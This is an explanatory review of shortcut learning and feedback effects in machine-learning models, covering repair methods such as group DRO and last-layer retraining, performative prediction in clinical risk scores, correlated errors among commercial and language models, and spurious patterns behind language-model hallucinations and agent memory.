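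The system can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a short piece of code. It also relies on a second language model to check whether an edit kept the original meaning. When an example contained several confirmed patterns, the system usually removed them together, which makes it harder to tell how much each one mattered.

A similar approach works for sound. In *UNCOVERING SHORTCUT LEARNING IN AUDIO CLASSIFIERS BY DISCOVERING RECURRING CONCEPTS*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They then silenced or masked parts of each recording to find which tenths of a second most influenced the classifier. Six audio models described the sounds in those parts, and a language model summarised the descriptions. The method reported a sound only if at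 least three of the six models identified it.

To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, the researchers also tested them on recordings without the accompanying sound. The table gives each classifier's recall, which is the average of the shares of target and other recordings that it got right.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | What the method reported besides the target |
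|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers had each learned a shortcut, and the method described three of the shortcuts clearly. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", although a person could identify it by listening to the recordings. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly did not report it.

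The result is promising, but the test was small and the researchers had chosen the shortcuts themselves. Someone who did not know which shortcuts they had chosen would also have had to investigate the reported sneezing, which was probably a small dog's high-pitched bark. For a classifier trained without laughter, the method reported an "explosion" that was actually dense applause. It also reported a "beep", which the researchers traced to music that had been cut off abruptly. Music accompanied half of the applause recordings they inspected, so the "beep" led them to another possible shortcut.

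### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model with the lowest loss in whichever group it does worst. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, give the two objectives, which in simpler notation are:

Ordinary training: minimise the average loss over all examples

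Group DRO: minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

Here L₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on up to Lₘ for group m. For the portable-scanner data, the four groups would be sick and healthy patients, with and without the mark. If the loss is the error rate, the model that uses only the mark has an average loss of 10% and a worst-group loss of 100%. The model that uses the lungs and is right 85% of the time has a loss of 15% on both measures. Ordinary training would therefore produce the model that uses the mark, while group DRO would produce the one that uses the lungs.

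A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising the few exceptions. In Delzer and Bender's simplest dataset, an ordinary network correctly classified every training image but only 1.8% of new images in the worst group. Group DRO can't correct such a network if its training loss is already close to zero in every group. Its developers therefore combined it with strong limits on the size of the network's weights and stopped training early.

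Group DRO also requires someone to assign every training example to a group. Paranjape and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a second network to sort the examples into groups. They trained this network to choose groups that maximize the worst group's loss, and the main network to reduce that loss. They report that accuracy in the known worst groups was 8% higher on average than with earlier methods for discovering groups.

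People who examined the groups found some plausible shortcuts, such as a link between hats or sunglasses and the label "not blond". But, as with OODSelect, a group may instead consist of difficult or wrongly labelled examples, so a person has to check each group.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features that the earlier layers extract. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the earlier layers have learned the real feature but the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers therefore keep the earlier layers unchanged and retrain only the last one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

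In the portable-scanner data, the smallest groups have 100 images each, so a balanced set would contain 400. The mark would appear on half of the sick patients' images and half of the healthy ones, so it would not help predict the diagnosis. The retrained layer would have to rely on the lungs. But retraining the last layer could not help if the earlier layers had not learned to recognise pneumonia in the lungs.

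This method is fast, but someone still has to identify the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the patterns that UNMASK had found. On a collection of online comments, they matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that other researchers had achieved with groups labelled by hand. UNMASK's groups also improved accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge how two sentences relate by the words they share.

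### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between data sources to decide which features to trust. Developers divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, and train the model to use features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them:

P(label | features) at hospital 1 = P(label | features) at hospital 2

In the portable-scanner example, 90% of patients with the mark are sick at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so the mark fails this test. If the signs of pneumonia in the lungs indicate illness at the same rate in both hospitals, they pass, and the developers don't have to identify the mark themselves.

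These methods need environments in which the shortcut's link to the outcome differs. If both hospitals used portable scanners only for their weakest patients, the methods would not detect the scanner mark as a shortcut. They would probably have missed the asthma rule too.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Each of these methods can look good in the study that introduces it, since its developers choose the datasets and the competing methods. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a standard comparison of methods designed to work on new sources of data. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the special methods. Delzer and Bender cite DomainBed among several independent comparisons with mixed results. In some of these, ordinary training did as well as or better than the best special methods.

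Drawing on DomainBed, Paranjape and colleagues note that many methods that claim not to need labelled groups for training still use them to choose between versions of a model. Ordinary training is also competitive if developers choose models this way. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to a new training method may therefore come from having good examples to test it on.

Delzer and Bender compared newer methods with group DRO and last-layer retraining when such examples were scarce. They made two versions of each of four datasets, with 1,000 images in each version for training and model selection. The tasks were to recognise smiles, blond hair, breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals, and the brightness of a small square. In each version, at least one group made up only 1% of the images. They also used a real collection of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's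 size was a natural shortcut for its stage of growth.

Three of the methods used tools for explaining networks:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and removes differences along it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes in that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each training image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

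For the portable-scanner data, CFKD might add the mark to a healthy patient's X-ray and keep the label "healthy". It can therefore create examples of a group entirely missing from the data.

The table averages the study's published results over the nine datasets. The methods other than CFKD had the correct group labels.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
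| Ordinary training | 65% | 22% |
| Last-layer retraining | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | 79% | 61% |
| CFKD | 84% | 63% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. But even CFKD averaged only 63% accuracy in the worst group, where guessing would give 50% because every task had two possible answers. On one version of the cancer dataset, it did not improve the average and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%.

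CFKD also had the advantage of a teacher network that the researchers had trained on a balanced version of each dataset, as a substitute for a human expert. A real expert might do as well, but would have to judge many edited images. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because in eight of the nine datasets it had only 32 balanced images, and the network had already seen all of them in training. Its developers had recommended using new images. With 372 balanced images of follicles, it raised average accuracy across groups from 73% to 83%, almost as high as CFKD's 84%. The follicle test set had only about 150 images, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The study also started from a single trained network for each dataset, although networks trained with different random seeds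 can learn different shortcuts.

### Choosing a model with two examples per group

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best on a validation set. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each minority group had only two validation images, so a model's accuracy in that group had to be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose one version of a model classifies 70% of the images from a minority group correctly and another classifies 50% correctly. On two independent images from that group, the better version scores higher only 47% of the time, ties 36% of the time, and scores lower 17% of the time. With 100 images, it would score higher more than 99% of the time.

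Using overall accuracy instead would give a steadier but often wrong answer. In the versions with two minority groups, the shortcut predicted the correct label for 98% of the validation images. One network scored 97.5% on such a validation set but averaged 51% across groups in the final test.

Delzer and Bender saw signs of this problem when they replaced the correct group labels with labels from the heat-map groups. Errors in the new labels usually made the repairs less effective, as expected. But group DRO sometimes did better with the worse labels, which the researchers attribute mainly to unreliable model selection. Wrong labels can also make a repair harmful. With these labels, RR-ClArC lowered average accuracy across groups on the follicle images from 73% to 69%.

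Collecting more data at random is inefficient. If a minority group makes up 1% of patients, a hospital needs about 10,000 randomly chosen patients to get 100 from that group. Searching for those patients directly is much faster, but the hospital can only do so if it already knows what distinguishes the group.

### Unknown confounders and named ones

Group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC remove a confounder that a person or another method has already identified. Controlled edits can confirm a suspected confounder but do not reveal unsuspected ones. G-AUDIT can flag an attribute that nobody suspected, if the records include it.

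Heat-map groups, UNMASK and the audio method can find a confounder that nobody recorded if it occupies a distinct part of an image, fits in a line of code or has a recognisable sound. The faint traces of a hospital that cover a whole X-ray meet none of these conditions. Scrambling the pixels might reveal that such a shortcut exists, and invariant risk minimisation might remove it if the hospitals differ enough. With either method, a developer still wouldn't know what the shortcut was.

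Even a clearly described pattern, like the asthma rule in the readable additive models, needs someone to judge it.

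## Since 2020: models that alter the data they are judged on, and models that fail together

The repairs in the previous section treat the data as fixed. But once a hospital or bank acts on a model's predictions, the model affects the records that its developers later use to test and retrain it. Checking the model with a second one may not reveal the errors, because models from different companies often fail on the same cases.

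### When a prediction changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Google's engineers described a related problem, hidden feedback loops, in 2015.

A performative prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate with ordinary care. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so the alarm appears to have been right about 20% of the patients instead of 80%. Treatment hides the risk, as it did for the asthmatics with pneumonia, but here the model prompted the treatment.

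If the developers retrain the alarm on these records, it learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If it flags only patients with a risk above 50%, it will now ignore them:

| Version | Predicted risk | What the doctors do | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Treat all 100 | 20 |
| Second, trained on the first version's results | 20% | Give ordinary care | 80 |
| Third, trained on the second version's results | 80% | Treat all 100 | 20 |

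With each retraining, the hospital switches between a useful alarm and a useless one.

### Stable models and good models

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with settings θ. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model people use. Here, a model has to be judged on the data it produces:

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

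Retraining chooses the model with the lowest loss on the data produced by the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. The alarm does not meet the last condition, because raising the predicted risk from 49% to 51% changes the treatment of all 100 patients.

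A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are in a riskier group and half are in a safer one. If the bank forecast a 50% default rate for everyone, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group would default. Raising or lowering a group's forecast by one percentage point raises or lowers its default rate by a quarter of a point.

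| Forecast for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 70% (most accurate) | 65% | 0.230 |

The forecasts for the safer group mirror these, at 40%, 36.7% and 30%. Retraining leads to the stable forecast, which matches the actual default rate. The forecast with the lowest error exaggerates the difference between the groups, because the higher interest it causes makes the riskier borrowers easier to predict. The higher interest also makes more of them default, and neither stability nor accuracy measures whether the borrowers are better off.

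The two forecasts in this example have similar errors. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss and the data meet certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with stronger feedback in which methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

Later research has made stability easier to reach. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a version of retraining that adds a penalty to prevent large changes from one model to the next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that update as data arrive converge to stability. The class covers those whose average loss eventually matches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. These results help an organisation whose model keeps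 changing, but it still has to check whether the stable model is good.

### Replacing a risk score that doctors already use

Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to estimate people's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. It calculates the third version of the score every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to plan care.

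*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version of a tool for predicting emergency admission, built from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could see the third version's scores during that period. If they gave extra care to patients with high scores, the characteristics that raised those scores may seem less risky in the new training data. The fourth version could then underestimate the risk of the patients the third version had helped.

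The new score had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for the old one. The held-out records came from the same period as the training records, so this test could not reveal the problem. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy. In the alarm example, doctors would see the original 80% instead of the retrained 20%. But they would also see the old score if a patient's risk had fallen for another reason, such as a better medicine that the patient would take regardless of the score. The researchers describe underestimation as a potential hazard and did not measure how much doctors' use of the old score had changed admissions.

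### Several models in the same hospital

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the use of models in intensive care to estimate how much such feedback could matter. They used data from 130,000 admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked.

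The researchers set the models to detect 90% of the patients who would die or develop acute kidney injury. They then measured the models' effective accuracy or their specificity, the share of the other patients a model correctly leaves unflagged.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model that predicts death after using it | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Build a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | It loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
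| Use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model's specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, its false alarms would double from 200 to 400 per 1,000 patients who did not need an alarm.

The first result has the same cause as the failure of the retrained alarm. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the second occurs because preventing one harm can prevent another. If doctors prevent kidney injury, some patients who would have died survive, and a new model learns the wrong relationship between their early symptoms and death. In the third scenario, doctors who act on one model's prediction change the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction is out of date. The hospital would need fresh measurements before using the second prediction, which can be expensive or impractical.

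Vaid and colleagues found no model-updating method that worked in every setting they simulated. Their results show what could happen but don't measure how much accuracy models have lost in real hospitals, because the effects depend on how doctors respond. The simulations also covered only models that answer a yes-or-no question from tables of patient data.

The researchers recommend that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions affected. Developers would then know which records were contaminated, but not what would have happened without the model. Leaving out the affected patients would not work for the alarm, because the remaining records would contain none of the high-risk patients it flagged.

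### Models that stay accurate while harming patients

A harmful model can look more accurate after it is put into use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. These patients would have benefited most from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

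With invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

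Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUROC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

Whether a rising AUROC is good news therefore depends on how the hospital treated patients before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the cases:

| Treatment before the model | Whom doctors treat now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
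|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the alarm in the last, where a falling AUROC is a sign of success. The table assumes that the model divides patients into only two groups, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet these assumptions, so the table is better for showing why AUROC can mislead than for judging a real model.

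van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same paper, suggest that successful treatment might also explain low scores such as that of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation. For the model's true detection rate to have been 60% instead of 33%, its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases of sepsis, twice as many as it caught in the records.

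Calibration is more informative than AUROC in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital changed no one's treatment, or it changed treatment only where the treatment had no effect. Poor calibration can therefore be evidence of harm or benefit. Retraining removes this evidence, because the new radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival under the harmful policy.

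*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could become permanent. In its hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one don't receive ECMO and die, so after retraining the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. Even if ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

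*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same problem for patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct in the records, even if it was mistaken.

One solution is to predict the outcome under a specific treatment, such as survival with and without ECMO. The pneumonia researchers lacked this kind of estimate. But as Balcarcel and colleagues point out, such estimates ideally require data from randomised trials, and those made from ordinary records depend on strong assumptions about unmeasured confounders.

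Another is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly chooses which hospitals or teams get access to the model, as the pneumonia researchers proposed doing with doctors. Such a trial can detect harm even when the model's accuracy improves, but it can take years, and the patients, treatments and model may change in that time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European medical regulators focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would not protect patients in the radiotherapy example.

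### Training on a model's own output

A language model can affect future training data more directly, because people publish its text and developers may later collect it. An editorial published with the simulation by Vaid and colleagues compared the two problems, noting that language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output (reported in ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models worsened over successive rounds of such training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers could avoid collapse by keeping the original data.

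The disagreement depends largely on whether each round's output replaces the earlier data or joins it. Suppose a collection of 100 documents includes one on a rare disease. A model trained on it writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of being about that disease. The probability that none of them is about it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the new documents replace the old ones and omit the disease, no later model can learn about it. Other topics disappear in the same way. One measure of diversity is the probability that two documents picked at random (possibly the same one twice) are about different topics. On average, this probability falls by 1% per round, so about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds.

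If the developers add the new documents to the old ones, the original document on the disease stays in the collection. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the total, so chance has less effect each time. In this example, average diversity falls by at most about 0.6%, no matter how many rounds follow.

Both calculations assume the model makes only random errors. If it never generated text about the rare disease, the original document would remain in the data, but after ten rounds it would be one of 1,100 documents. Developers also need to know which data are original in order to keep them, which is harder if they collect text from the web after people have published a lot of model output.

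The Scottish proposal to continue using the old risk score relies on a similar idea, because that score keeps information from before the doctors' response changed the records.

### People whom every system gets wrong

When one company's speech recogniser fails on a person's accent, trying another is little help if the other products fail on it too. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of this problem by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues. They analysed the answers of nine commercial models, three each for text, images and speech, on 11 datasets with 1.7 million examples from 2020 to 2022.

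In every setting studied, all the models succeeded together or failed together more often than expected. Testing each system separately would not reveal this, because three systems can each be right for 90% of people whether or not they fail the same people.

When one company improved its model, the number of people whom every model misclassified fell by less than expected, because the improvement mostly helped people whom the other models already classified correctly.

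Models may share some failures because a case is hard for anyone, such as a recording with too much noise. The researchers could partly test this explanation with a dermatology dataset of 656 images, which had answers from three models and two dermatologists. The models tended to succeed or fail together more than expected on dark skin, but slightly less on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. This is some evidence that the images of dark skin were not simply harder, though two dermatologists are a small comparison group. The researchers could not determine why the commercial models shared failures, because the companies did not disclose their training data.

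### Correlated errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of language models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both had answered incorrectly, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
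|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time.

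Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. An incorrect answer key could also make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. This may have affected the results of *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested answered incorrectly. On some of these, all 37 chose the same answer.

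When many employers use language models to rank applicants, the similarity of the models' errors has mixed effects. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

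In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Successful applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred when every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. A more diverse set of models therefore does not benefit everyone, especially if the diversity comes from less accurate models.

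### Why a second model is a weak check

Suppose a language model answers 100 four-choice questions incorrectly, and a second model answers the same questions as a check. A person investigates whenever the two models' answers differ.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model's wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Second model is also wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | About 3 | 30 |

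The first column assumes the second model is wrong 10% of the time and picks among the three wrong answers at random. The second assumes it is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and uses the 60% agreement rate from Helm. The person misses about ten times as many errors in the second case. Agents that check one another's work can have the same weakness.

Correlated errors also distort scores when developers use one language model to grade another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In tests by Kim and colleagues, graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against answers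 known to be correct.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

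For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the vote could not identify which model to trust. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding, which means giving a model outside evidence. For a legal question, a model could check an answer against the text of the law instead of against another model's answer.

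## Since 2022: shortcuts in language models

Language models may give the same wrong answers partly because they learn the same misleading patterns from similar text. Some patterns link a word or a sentence structure to an answer. Models pick up others later, when developers train them on people's preferences or when an agent stores records of its earlier tasks.

### Clues that annotators left in their wording

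In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI (the MNLI that Ravuru and Srivastava later used to test UNMASK). Each pair is labelled as implication, contradiction or neither. Crowd workers created the pairs by reading one sentence and writing three others, one for each label.

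A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI pairs and about 53% of the MultiNLI pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time. Workers had often used words such as "nobody" to write contradictions, and added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", to write sentences that might or might not be true. Many of the original sentences described photographs of dogs, so "cat" also became a sign of contradiction.

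One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI, but only 72.7% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier got wrong. Deleting the easy pairs would not necessarily help, because if developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in the other two classes and becomes a new clue.

Language models leave similar clues when they write the sentences themselves. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only one sentence of each pair, and trained on one language model's sentences, worked better on other language models' sentences than on those written by people. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody" and "never" signalled contradiction in SNLI. Switching off its method for reducing reliance on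 such clues lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The test pairs contain the same clues, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

A model can also associate a topic with the structure of the sentences about it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

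To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. They then tested the models with the usual structure for a fact and with a structure from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had these accuracies:

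| Wording of the prompt | Usual structure | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the structure stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model made little use of those words' meanings. But the model rarely gave the expected answer to nonsense, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment.

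The drop in the last column is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately used neutral wording, such as "association", so a prompt's structure was often the only clue to which fact would answer it. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not that they would use it instead of the wording if the wording made the question clear.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on judging whether a post was positive or negative. They counted a structure as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. With synonyms in the prompt, accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar structures to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but stayed at 0.33 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Some drop was likely whatever the cause, because a model that fails with one wording will probably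 fail with a close synonym too. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what data the companies had used for training. They did not test reasoning models.

### Invented people with familiar surnames

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the chosen words or different answers to the same question when it is repeated. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these detectors work when the false statement comes from a spurious correlation.

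The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. To control how strongly a surname predicted an attribute, they set the probability, ρ, that the surname determined it. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random from all possible values.

They trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people and then asked where people were born. In one test, half of the questions used real names from the training data, and half used the same names with a different middle name, making people who weren't in the data. A good detector would separate the recalled facts from the made-up ones. Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. Detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence also got worse.

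Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models refused to answer questions about unfamiliar people. They also recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about, mostly because they refused too often.

### Why confidence and consistency are poor warnings

Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities, and a model answers with the same frequencies as its training data. If surnames are unrelated to birthplace, the model is equally likely to name any of the cities for a person who does not appear in that data. Asked ten times, it will name ten different cities about 63% of the time, which makes the guessing easy to detect.

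If ρ is 0.9, the probability that it names the city associated with the surname is

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 0.90

The model will now give the same answer about nine times out of ten. A detector that accepts consistent answers will accept this one, even if the person doesn't exist.

The model's confidence may be about right on average. For real people who were not in its training data, the surname would point to the right city 90% of the time. But the model would be just as confident about the 10% it got wrong, so its confidence could not separate wrong answers from right ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Confidence measures how strongly the training data favour an answer, and it can come from either a remembered fact or a strong correlation.

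Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. In one region of their invented data, 99% of the labels are +1 and 1% are −1, so the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that generalises well outputs nearly 0.98 for new examples there, including those whose true label is −1. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 will accept these errors. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check, because it would have no confidence about new ones, but nearly useless on them. The proof covers a standard statistical method and an idealised, very wide network, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't prove that every language model behaves this way.

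To test models on real facts, the researchers used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in a model's answer. One question asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which had about eight times as much overlap with the term "computer scientist" as the correct answer did.

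Answers from models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were more consistent and had higher stated confidence when this overlap was high. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since frequent pairings may also be correct more often. The detector results are stronger evidence. On two open models, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. However, overlap in Wikipedia is only a rough measure of what a model learned, and the researchers could not vary it independently as they had varied ρ.

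### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

Some agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble a new task. If a stored record contains a misleading pattern, the agent can follow the pattern and store the result, which may reinforce it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied this in household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping.

The study looked for patterns caused by confounders recorded in the data, confounders missing from it, or collider bias, which can arise when the memory keeps only some records. Suppose an agent does 50 tasks with usual methods and 50 with unusual ones, and half of each group succeed. If it stores every success and every task done with an unusual method, its memory will contain 25 tasks with usual methods, all successful, and 50 with unusual methods, of which only 25 succeeded. Unusual methods will then seem to cause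 failure, although they made no difference to the success rate.

The researchers used two checks to decide whether an association was spurious. The first is a test of conditional independence, which asks whether the association disappears once the confounder is taken into account. For numerical data, they calculated a partial correlation:

r(X, Y given C) = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / (√(1 − r_XC²) × √(1 − r_YC²))

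In the household tasks, visiting the fridge first correlated with success at 0.62. After the researchers accounted for the type of task, the suspected confounder, the correlation fell to 0.03. Correlations of 0.80 between task type and visiting the fridge first, and 0.76 between task type and success, would produce this drop.

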